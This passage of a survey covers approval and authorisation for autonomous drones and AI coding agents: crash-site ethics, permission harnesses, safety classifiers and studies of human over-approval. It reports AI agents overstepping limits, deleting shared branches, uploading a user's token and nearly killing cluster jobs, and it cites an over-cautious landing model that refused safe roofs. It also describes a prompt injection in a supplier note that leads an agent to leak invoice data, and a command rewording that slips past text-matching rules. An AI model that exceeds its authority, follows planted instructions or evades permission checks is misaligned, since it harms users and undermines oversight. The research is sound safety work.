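The agent chooses the road. The field with people is the worst option because it has a violation at rank 5. The road and the field with power lines each have a violation at rank 4, but the field with power lines also has one at rank 3.

An official can read and dispute such a ranking before the flight more easily than a formula with dozens of weights. But ETHAN checks only whether a plan might violate a concern, not how badly or how probably, so a field with one walker counts the same as a full stadium. The village and the outpost both carry the label "people", so ETHAN rates the two plans as equally ethical if they have no other differences. To separate them, someone would have to add a finer distinction, such as the number of people or, following the necessity doctrine, whether they were already in the aircraft's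 path.

The rankings also vary between situations. Dennis and colleagues propose a general order in which harming people is worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the drone and damaging property. In the fuel scenario, however, damaging infrastructure is ranked as worse than damaging the drone. An official who had approved only the general order would not have approved the one the drone uses in this scenario.

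A mistake in the numbers could be fatal. In another scenario, a drone's brakes fail on the runway while a manned aircraft is crossing ahead. A collision with that aircraft is the worst outcome in the text's ranking, but it has the lowest number in the printed code. With those numbers, ETHAN's selection rule would send the drone at the manned aircraft. The listing is probably a misprint, since the agent turned left in the researchers' account.

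### What model checking proved

Model checking explores every possible run of a program to test whether a property always holds. Dennis and colleagues used it on an ETHAN agent trying to avoid an intruding aircraft. They proved that whenever the agent chose a plan that violated a concern, all the plans it hadn't tried would violate something at least as serious. Each proof took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states of the model. Engineers run these checks before the flight, so checking uses none of the time a falling drone has left.

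*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes how the group later checked a version of the emergency landing that added an empty field to the three landing sites. The model checker tested the agent with every combination of these sites and confirmed, for example, that it would land on the road only if the empty field was unavailable.

These proofs assume that the planner has labelled the plans correctly. In the original prototype, the researchers wrote the planner's answers by hand for each scenario, so they didn't test whether a drone could tell an empty field from one with people in it. Sogokon and colleagues raise a similar problem with an earlier project that checked a drone against Britain's Rules of the Air. The project's proof is useful only if the formal rules mean the same as the written ones and the model behaves like the real aircraft. The project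 formalised three passages from a document of about 15,000 words.

The proofs also can't show that the ranking is right. Having the people affected approve the rules isn't enough to solve this, as an example from Dennis and Fisher's own work illustrates. They programmed a smart home to follow the doctrine of double effect, under which a bad effect may not be the means to a good one. There was a fire at night, and people needed the lights on to find their way out. The designers had given people's safety a value of +10 and the lights a value of −1, because lights use electricity. The software therefore treated the lights as a bad effect that was the means to a good one, and did not evacuate the house.

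Each part of that specification looks reasonable, and someone approving it could easily have missed the problem, as its designers did. Dennis and Fisher recommend also testing such systems in scenarios where the right answer is known, such as a house on fire. For a crash, one test could be whether the drone ever chooses an occupied site when it can safely reach an empty one. Such tests can't settle the choice between the village and the outpost, because people disagree about the right answer.

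### The drone dilemma

Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, programmed three ethical frameworks and applied them to the same choice. A military drone is on its way to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an important ammunition factory. Before it gets there, the launcher fires a missile at a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can block the missile, which will destroy the drone and leave the factory in danger, or it can go on to destroy the launcher, in which case the missile will harm the civilians.

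| Decision | Utilitarian ethics | Deontological ethics | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the missile | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Destroy the launcher | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Depends on the method of comparison |

The utilitarian program favours blocking the missile because its designers ranked people above goods, and it can't evaluate either decision without that ranking. The ranking makes any harm to a person outweigh any loss of goods, however large, so the program, like ETHAN, doesn't account for scale.

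In deontological ethics, what matters is the decision itself rather than its consequences. Both options here are acceptable by that standard, but only because the designers had labelled both as good.

The doctrine of double effect forbids the drone from blocking the missile, because the drone's destruction would be the means of saving the civilians. This is the same mistake as in the smart home example, with a drone instead of lights. Bonnemains and colleagues themselves ask whether people shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself for a human life.

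Whether the doctrine permits the attack on the launcher depends on how the program compares the harm with the benefits. Under one method, the harm is acceptable if at least one benefit justifies it, and the designers assumed that saving the factory does. Under the other, every benefit has to justify the harm by itself, and keeping the drone intact does not. This stricter method has the absurd consequence that the attack would pass if it saved only the factory but fail if it also saved the drone.

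The utilitarian and deontological programs both permit the drone to block the missile, while the deontological program and one version of double effect permit it to attack the launcher. No option satisfies all three. Bonnemains and colleagues conclude that one framework isn't enough, and mention voting among frameworks as something to study, though someone would still have to choose which frameworks to include.

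The frameworks would judge the choice between the village and the outpost on different grounds. A utilitarian program that values all lives equally would send the drone where fewer people are likely to die. A deontological program would need someone to decide whether steering towards a village is a bad act in itself. Double effect would not rule out either site for using deaths as a means to an end, because the deaths at one place don't save the people at the other. Its verdict would depend on whether the harm is proportionate. Bonnemains and colleagues also assume that the machine knows the effects of each decision for certain, which is rarely true in a crash.

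They suggest that a machine could show its operator the arguments for and against each option. An operator can't weigh three ethical theories in 25 seconds, so such a display would be more useful to the people who choose the default before the flight.

### Safe2Ditch

Engineers who build crash systems mostly try to avoid this dilemma by having the aircraft look for empty ground. *Safe2Ditch Autonomous Crash Management System for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Glaab, Glaab and colleagues, 2018) describes NASA's design for drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms). The system protects people first, then property, and the drone last.

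Before the flight, someone loads a list of possible crash sites with each site's position, size and probability of being clear. In an emergency, the software estimates how long the drone can stay in the air and discards the sites the drone can't reach. It scores the rest by distance, size and probability of being clear, using weights that people can set in advance. A camera monitors the chosen site during the descent, and if something is moving there, the drone can divert to another. If no listed site is within reach, the drone immediately starts to descend from where it is.

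The software makes the final choice during the emergency without asking anyone. According to NASA's *Safe2Ditch Technology*, it works "without any assistance from a safety pilot or ground station". Glaab and colleagues explain that this speeds up the response and makes the drone less dependent on its radio link. In effect, the people who prepare the list and the weights authorise the choice in advance.

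In 2018 the team made 13 test flights in Virginia. The prototype couldn't yet detect failures, so a safety pilot started each emergency with a switch. In about half the flights, a radio-controlled car with a foam board on top stood in for a person at the preferred site. The camera system detected the car within one or two seconds. But it took an average of 11 seconds to work out that the car was inside the site and divert when the drone had been cruising at 60 metres. From 120 metres it took an average of 40 seconds, which would be too late in the example with a 25-second deadline. The system made no unnecessary diversions in the flights without the car. It recognised only moving objects, so it could have missed someone asleep on the grass.

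Petty, Glaab and Glaab, in *Safe2Ditch Steer-to-Clear Development and Flight Testing*, report a harder test from 2019. The drone had only one site available, and the car was driving around in one quarter of it. The drone had to land in the opposite quarter, and made its final decision at a height of 20 metres. It succeeded in 13 of 19 flights. The camera reliably detected the car, but errors in the sensor data sometimes led the software to misjudge the car's position on the ground.

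### When the software finds no acceptable site

Other systems look for a landing site during the emergency instead of choosing one from a list. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, a 2022 paper, describes a drone in which one program proposes landing zones from camera images and a second program accepts or rejects them. If it rejects them all, the drone opens a parachute where it is.

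That default is fine over a park, but it could be lethal over a motorway. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) rates a busy road as the worst place in a city for a drone to come down, because even a parachute landing there can cause an accident that kills several people. A default for a city therefore has to account for what is below the drone on each part of its route.

*Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025) tested a system that judges landing sites using a vision-language model, which interprets pictures and text. It landed safely in 15 of 20 trials, each time on an open rooftop. Two other landings were on cluttered rooftops and two were on highways. One of the highways had no visible traffic, but cars could have appeared. ETHAN's empty public road has the same weakness.

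In the remaining trial, the model kept rejecting safe sites. Near the end, it mistook some pipes for birds and, to protect them, refused to land on a clear roof. Because it was too cautious about each site, it exceeded the system's limit of ten rounds and lost the chance to choose one. The system then forced a landing.

A language model can also use facts that a camera can't capture. *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site* (2026) gives its model the time of day and information about nearby events, such as a football match, so that it can anticipate crowds. The paper reports that its system identified risks better than the baselines, but lists the delay from running models in the cloud as a limitation. A damaged drone may also have lost its connection to the cloud.

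### Crash points chosen before take-off

For larger drones, planners may choose the crash site before take-off. The FAA's *5-2-9 Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a notice to American air traffic controllers, covers aircraft that have lost contact with their pilots, including the military's Global Hawk. It says the procedure for such a flight should include a route, places to circle, altitudes, and "preplanned flight termination points", where the flight can be deliberately ended if recovery isn't feasible.

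The flight's official authorisation or waiver contains these details, and controllers must have them available. If the link fails, the aircraft follows the procedure and the controllers coordinate other traffic around it. Nobody asks the pilot to approve the crash point at that moment, because that is impossible with the link down.

Planning ahead gives people hours to make a decision they would otherwise have to make in seconds, and lets them pick places far from any houses. But the aircraft has to be able to reach the chosen place, and the planning has to be done properly. In June 2018 a Global Hawk was flying to the Middle East when an oil leak made its engine fail. According to *Oil Leak, Improper Mission Planning Caused 2018 RQ-4 Crash* (Everstine, 2020), the crews hadn't properly planned which airfields it could divert to along the route, and it crashed.

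### Automatic landing with people on board

Some light aircraft can land themselves if the pilot can't. Garmin's Autoland, which came into service in 2020, takes over when a passenger presses a button or when it detects that the pilot has stopped responding. It then chooses a runway based on weather, fuel and runway length, and informs air traffic control by radio.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency in December 2025, when it landed a King Air near Denver after the cabin lost pressure. It engaged automatically, without asking for approval. The two pilots were conscious and could have vetoed it by taking back control, but they let it continue. Autoland has an easier task than the damaged drone because it needs a working aircraft and lands on a runway, where nobody should be in the way.

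### Asking about the ground instead of the choice

A drone that has to hit one of two inhabited places, such as a village and an outpost, could ask its operator for facts instead of a decision. Safe2Ditch already stores the probability that each site is clear. If the operator reported that the villagers had left that morning, similar software could raise the probability for the village and choose again. The operator's knowledge would then influence the crash site, but an operator with relatives at the outpost would not be free to choose between the two groups.

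The operator could still lie to save their relatives, and the screen would have to make clear that the answer may determine where the drone crashes. Asking before anything fails would be safer. Someone could update the list of occupied places throughout the flight, and a second person could check it, because neither would have to finish within 25 seconds.

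## How do software agents request approval?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as programs that run commands, send messages or delete files. It can usually wait much longer for an answer than a falling aircraft can, because an email it hasn't sent today can go out tomorrow. The model only writes a *tool call*, which names a tool and describes what the tool should do. A surrounding program, the *harness*, then carries out the call or stops it. Either the harness holds the call and requests a person's approval, or the model decides by itself to request approval first.

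The harness is more dependable than the model. Anthropic explains in its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code that the program, not the model, enforces permission rules. Telling the model to be careful changes what it attempts, but not what the harness allows.

### One command from proposal to answer

Suppose a developer types "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, and teams keep copies of them on a shared server. The agent finds one that looks abandoned and proposes `git push origin --delete login-fix`, which deletes it from the server for the whole team. Anthropic lists six checks that Claude Code makes, in this order:

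1. Hooks, which are small programs that the user or their organisation has added, can deny the call.
2. A matching deny rule blocks the call.
3. A matching ask rule sends it to a person.
4. The session's permission mode may settle it. Manual mode passes the call on, while "bypass permissions" mode approves nearly everything that gets this far.
5. A matching allow rule lets the call run.
6. If nothing has settled the matter, the harness asks a person.

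The order in which a harness checks its rules determines which one applies when they overlap. If one rule requires approval for every `git push` command and a narrower one allows this deletion, Claude Code still requests approval. Docker's *Permissions* describes another harness that checks allow rules before ask rules, so the same two rules would let the deletion run. A team that copied its rules from Claude Code to that harness could lose a safeguard without noticing.

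These rules match the text of a command, and the same command can be written in several ways. A rule against commands that begin with `git push` doesn't match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic warns that such a rule covers the form the agent usually writes and is not a security boundary. For a firmer limit, it recommends a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts the files and network addresses a command can reach.

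If an ask rule matches, the harness pauses and shows the developer the command, a short description and a choice of answers. The drone's request about the truck contained much more information. The basic prompt has no field for expected harm or alternatives, so the developer has to know or find out whether a colleague still needs the branch.

Anthropic describes several possible answers. The developer can approve the command as it stands, or edit it first, for example so that it deletes only their own copy of the branch. They can also deny it and give a reason, which the model can use to try something else. Other harnesses work similarly. Letta's *Permissions* describes a function that approves, denies or edits individual calls.

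Two of the answers a developer can give to Claude Code's approval prompt may have unexpected effects. If the developer adds a comment to a "yes", the model receives it only after the command has run, so "yes, but save a backup first" comes too late. Answering "yes, and don't ask again" creates a rule that authorises later actions in advance. For shell commands, the rule applies to every later session in the same project. Claude Code offers this option only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow.

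The harness can wait indefinitely, or save the session and resume it when the answer arrives. It seldom needs a deadline, but Anthropic's Claude Code has one for commands that would delete something critical, such as the user's home folder. In the modes that skip most prompts, it waits two minutes for the user to respond, then denies the command. After three such prompts go unanswered, it denies further commands of this kind immediately until the user sends a new message. The default is therefore not to act, as it is for the armed drone, and the agent can continue with other work.

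Claude Code also sends the model's factual questions, such as which database to use, through the same channel as its permission requests. In *SemaClaw*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present an open-source harness for personal agents that likewise handles both. They object to leaving permission checks to individual tools or applications, because an agent chooses its steps as it goes and nobody can foresee them all. SemaClaw's PermissionBridge instead builds the checks into the program that runs the agent and requires explicit authorisation before high-risk operations.

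Asking a person for approval doesn't establish that they have the authority to give it. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem on shared scientific computers. Its agents need the user's approval to change anything, and each action runs under that user's identity and within their privileges. A scientist who isn't allowed to delete a colleague's data therefore can't authorise an agent to delete it.

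### Sorting actions by reversibility and impact

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in an afternoon, so the harness has to let most of them through. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, call the usual solution an "approval gate". It blocks some actions outright, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. They sort actions by whether anyone can undo them and by how much damage a mistake would do. Deleting a customer database, unlike renaming a project file, is hard to undo and can do serious damage.

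The text of a command often isn't enough to classify it. `git reset --hard` discards changes that the developer hasn't saved to the project's history, so it is harmless if there are none. Claude Code therefore checks for unsaved changes before it evaluates such a command. Ownership also matters, separately from reversibility and impact. By default, Claude Code lets an agent delete jobs it started earlier in the session, but not jobs it found already running.

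Huang and Zhou observe that the gate stops safe actions if its categories are too coarse. Categories that are too fine are a burden to keep up to date. Stopping a harmless action usually wastes a minute, while the effects of letting a harmful one through may be permanent, which is a good reason to err towards asking. But people who are asked too often get into the habit of clicking "yes" without thinking.

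Anthropic has moved much of this sorting to a second model, the *classifier*, which reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic announced the change for some plans in August in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), partly because users approve nearly every approval prompt, and later extended it to interactive sessions on all plans. If authorisation is a decision by a person, the classifier can only judge whether the user's instructions already granted it.

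The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in tests, an early version wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions and missed about nine (17 per cent) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 per cent.

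In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had approved it, so better sorting by reversibility and impact wouldn't have helped. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as approval for a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. It also treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions later.

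Claude Code's current rules are stricter about what counts as consent. According to Anthropic, a user who says "you can force-push" must also name the branch, and the approval covers one action unless the user says it applies to later ones too. A prohibition such as "don't push" also counts, but the classifier checks the conversation for it each time, so it can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. A user who needs the prohibition to hold has to write a deny rule.

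If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In an unattended run, the blocked action doesn't happen.

### Damage without approval

The example of the branches comes from Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the server and deleted those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

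In another case, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Anyone who holds the token can act as the engineer on GitHub, where the code is stored. The engineer can cancel the token but can't undo anything already done with it. Anthropic attributes both incidents to an overeager agent that was trying to help and took a step its user hadn't intended. Anthropic describes the incidents only briefly and doesn't say how much damage they did, but a developer has little reason to invent failures of its own product.

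A later near miss could have been far more expensive. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which a cluster runs its software. Claude had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

Serious harm also occurs when people approve each step. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting records from a live database, in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. The comparison is suggestive at best, since users had chosen their own modes and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

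### DelegationBench

An agent that had asked about the branches of its own accord would have avoided the damage without any rule. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, tested how well models recognise when to do this. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model chooses one of four responses:

- *Act*, if it has the permission and information it needs.
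- *Ask for permission*, if the action is clear and possible but the user should approve it first.
- *Request information*, if a necessary fact is missing, such as which of two files with the same name the user means.
- *Refuse*, if there is some other reason not to act, such as harm.

Ten models went through every scenario five times. Pochampally compared their answers with the majority view of three computer science students, who agreed with one another only moderately. The models matched that view in 51 to 73 per cent of cases. A crude rule that mainly looked for risky words matched it in 69 per cent, more often than eight of the ten models. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, to show how little such a score proves.

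Some pairs of scenarios differ in only one feature, such as whether the agent moves a file to the Trash or deletes it permanently. When the action was irreversible, the models acted 17 to 63 percentage points less often, depending on the model. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. Changing the instruction so that the user no longer asked for the action had the largest effect, 78 to 100 points.

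The students were more permissive about unrequested actions and would have allowed 8 of the 12. In one of these, a user asks the agent to review tomorrow's calendar for conflicts, and the agent proposes to move a meeting. Most of the students would have allowed this, but none of the models did. People evidently disagree about how much an ordinary instruction authorises, so no model can match everyone's judgement.

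Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. All ten asked for permission less often than they had when judging a proposed action:

| Model | Agreement with the students (%) | Asked when judging (%) | Asked when acting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.1 | 19.2 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.4 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0 | 24.6 | 14.6 |
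| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.5 | 15.8 | 4.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.6 | 10.0 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.7 | 32.5 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.5 | 23.3 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.9 | 40.0 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4 | 47.5 | 4.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 58.7 | 23.4 | 5.7 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students most and asked most often when judging, but it hardly ever asked when it had the tools. A buyer who relied on the first two columns would therefore choose badly. The table can't show why the model asked less, because the second test also hid the proposed action, changed the answer format and never mentioned permission. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Designing for Doubt* that benchmarks, product metrics and default settings all reward agents for going ahead, even without the authorisation they need. Those rewards could explain the drop, but Pochampally's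 tests don't show whether they do.

Models did far better with a written policy. In a separate study, models from five families acted without approval in only 2 of the 600 cases (0.33 per cent) where the policy required it. When the user refused permission, no model took the forbidden action in any of 268 trials.

Most of the models' apparent tendency to ask for approval too often came from faulty tasks, which told the model to send a message without showing it the text. Across all tasks, the models responded correctly in 99.7 per cent of the cases that required approval but only 73.5 per cent of those in which they were free to act. Without the faulty tasks, the figures were 97.3 and 95.3 per cent.

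A smaller set of 20 cases varied whether the user had given permission and whether a necessary fact was missing. The models responded correctly in 90 per cent of trials with permission and 80 per cent without it. The score without permission falls to 65 per cent under stricter scoring, which rejects any question that asks for permission and a missing fact together. Some of those questions were sensible, so the stricter figure probably understates the models' performance.

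Some models asked again after the user had approved an action. After Pochampally repaired the faulty tasks, the GPT-5.6, Gemini and Qwen models always carried out the approved action, while Claude asked again in 5 of 15 trials and GPT-OSS in 9 of 15. These samples are small, and in the main experiment only 14 of 227 approvals led to a repeated request. A harness could prevent most repeats by keeping its own record of approvals, so that the model doesn't have to work out whether it has permission.

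The wording of the question mattered more. A plain "yes" led to action in 117 of 120 cases where the model had simply asked for permission. It led to action in 65 per cent of cases where the model had offered alternatives, and in a third of cases where it had asked about timing, because "yes" doesn't answer "now or later?".

Three of the models also took a test with explicit rules about when to act and when to ask, and scored 97 to 100 per cent. Pochampally also cites AuthorizationBench, whose 286 tasks are based on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. Agents overstepped in 10.5 to 26.6 per cent of runs, less often if they had asked the user first. Models seem to follow a clear rule about permission much better than they infer one from a vague instruction. The developer with the old branches should therefore tell the agent to ask before it deletes anything from the server, and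 add an ask rule in case the agent fails to ask.

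## What do people do when a machine asks for approval?

An ask rule protects the branches on the server only if the developer reads the request and answers it sensibly. In *Human-robot systems facing ethical conflicts*, Julien Collart, Thibault Gateau, Ève Fabre and Catherine Tessier tested how people answer in the case of the falling aircraft. Each of the 22 participants supervised ten simulated aircraft over a city while adjusting flight parameters and following memorised instructions, so they were already busy when a damaged aircraft had to come down. The two possible crash sites were both inhabited in one scenario and both uninhabited in the other. The screen showed the site the aircraft would choose by default, and the participant could confirm it, change it or do nothing.

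Only one participant left the choice to the aircraft. Collart and colleagues had predicted that people would distrust the default, but according to the eye-tracking data, 19 of the 22 never saw it, so they can't have been rejecting it. The researchers listed the bad design of the decision windows as a limitation of the experiment. A veto has the same weakness, because operators can't knowingly stop a choice they haven't noticed.

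Participants took 14.1 seconds on average to choose between two inhabited sites and 11.9 seconds to choose between two empty ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 7.6 seconds for the inhabited sites, so a 25-second deadline would probably be enough for most operators but not all. The order of the two cases also affected the times, perhaps because the first crash came as a surprise.

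According to the researchers' slides, 18 of the 22 participants "chose the residential place", for reasons such as the number of people there and their youth. The researchers describe this as a utilitarian point of view, which suggests that the participants spared the residential area. But "chose" could also mean that they crashed the aircraft there, so the result is poor evidence about whom operators would save.

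### Following wrong advice

An operator who notices the machine's choice may still accept it too easily. This tendency, *automation bias*, can lead people to act on wrong advice or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both tendencies in 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice was labelled as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, who was described as either extensively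 tested or still in training. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That may be right, but these rates combine good and bad advice, and changing an answer is only a mistake if the advice is wrong. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers over 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every practice round right.

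Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study aged 25 or under who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. In only the trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

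This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training prevents automation bias. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public sample got only 52 per cent, about what guessing would achieve, and so had little reason not to take advice. The difference in automation bias remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but the cadets also knew more about AI and took the test three years after the public sample did.

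Both groups appeared to reject correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but that figure is probably too high. The public sample's total of 1,592 trials is close to the number of easy rounds with AI advice expected from 702 people (702 × 5 × 0.45 ≈ 1,580), so the count seems to include people who already agreed with the advice and had no reason to switch.

The cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser, whether human or AI, was described as extensively tested. Advisers described this way were no more accurate than the others. Trusting such a description is sensible if it is true, but an operator in the field may have no way to check.

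Participants in these experiments also had to give an answer before they saw the advice. When a drone requests approval, operators see the machine's conclusion first, so they may be more easily influenced than the cadets were.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that people deferred to a robot even when its advice was random. Participants had to tell enemy combatants from civilians on uncertain visual evidence, and they reversed their identifications when the robot disagreed. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen, and people trusted the most humanlike version only modestly more than the least humanlike one.

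People seem much more sceptical when a machine gives moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, many participants questioned whether a robot adviser could understand morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and none mentioned following its advice blindly, though someone who defers to a machine without realising it wouldn't mention it. The two results are compatible, since an operator could reject a drone's moral advice and still accept its identification of a truck as a launcher, which may then decide whether the attack goes ahead.

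### Patriot missiles and target lists in Gaza

In 2003, two accidents involving American Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people in friendly aircraft, including a British Tornado. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures. The automated systems for tracking aircraft and telling friend from foe contributed to both accidents, and standard practice was to rely on the automated settings.

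A crew that follows established practice isn't necessarily biased. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures tell people to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation. Training operators to be sceptical would help only if their orders gave them the time and authority to disagree. Crews can also trust a system too little, as when the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their own system's correct identification of a civilian airliner.

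Lavender is an Israeli database used to recommend people as targets in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers described it to +972 Magazine and Local Call, which shared their testimony with the *Guardian*. They said Lavender at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men whom AI had linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The army reportedly approved its wide use after finding that a sample was 90 per cent accurate. One officer reported spending 20 seconds on each target and reviewing dozens a day, and claimed to have "zero added-value as a human" beyond giving a stamp of approval.

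The Israeli military replied that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports that reviews lasted only seconds were probably wrong. Citing the *Washington Post*, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

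The dispute is hard to settle from public evidence. One anonymous officer's account doesn't establish how long other analysts took, and analysts may not have made the independent checks that a directive required. If the 90 per cent figure was right and applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men did not belong on it. Analysts might not have been able to identify them by looking at the same data for longer. They would have needed other evidence, and permission to remove a target when that evidence was missing.

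The number of recommendations also limits how carefully people can check them. Aviv Kohavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that another system, the Gospel, could produce 100 targets in Gaza a day, whereas analysts might produce 50 a year. The American military wants similar speed. According to Kahn and colleagues, an army corps using the Maven Smart System matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with only 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Even with good software, 20 people have far less time to question each recommendation than 2,000 would.

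### Approving almost everything

Companies that make software agents have much better data on approvals than armed forces publish. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts; an earlier figure was 93 per cent. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless.

For an experiment by Anthropic, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

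The testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea that repeated requests make people less attentive, but it isn't conclusive, because people who get through 50 prompts may be hasty to begin with. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that its classifier did better. Still, the commands were obviously dangerous, and low stakes alone are unlikely to explain such a low rate.

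The testers' results offer little support for having a person check whatever the classifier lets through. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, which would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. A person who knew that the classifier had already approved a command might look even less closely.

Many users avoid approval requests. Anthropic found that 62 per cent had either used the mode that bypasses nearly all prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users let the company's coding agent, Codex, run every command that began with "python" without asking. Such a rule permits almost anything, because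 a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere.

Trębacz and colleagues describe a typical set of 10,000 actions by Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. An automated reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and asked the user in the other three. The reviewer's approval rate of about 99 per cent is even higher than that of Anthropic's users, but the two rates measure different things because a program made OpenAI's decisions. Neither rate by itself shows how many of the approved actions were harmful.

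Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Plans arrive less often than commands and describe work the user cares about, so people may read them more carefully. But they may also reject a plan only because they want something different, so the figure does not show that they would notice a dangerous step.

### Showing the consequences

A request can also mislead people who read it carefully. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to check invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so a prompt that shows only this step gives the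 user no reason to refuse.

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval prompts with 80 volunteers, 20 for each prompt. Every participant judged 12 requests, six of them unsafe. The first prompt briefly described the action, and the second added the command's exact details. The third added the user's original restriction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect, for example that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that approval would send it to the auditor. It did not tell participants whether this broke the user's restriction.

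| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved (%) | Legitimate requests approved (%) | Median time (seconds) | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0 | 91.7 | 16.3 | 27.3 |
| Exact command | 43.3 | 90.0 | 23.4 | 31.6 |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5 | 87.5 | 38.6 | 44.3 |
| Restriction and stated consequence | 24.2 | 85.8 | 33.2 | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. They approved far fewer unsafe requests with the full log than with the short description, but took more than twice as long and reported a much heavier workload. Stating the consequence saved about five seconds and appeared to reduce unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment. However, the interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, and with only 20 people per design, the experiment can't rule out that the statement made no difference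 to what people approved.

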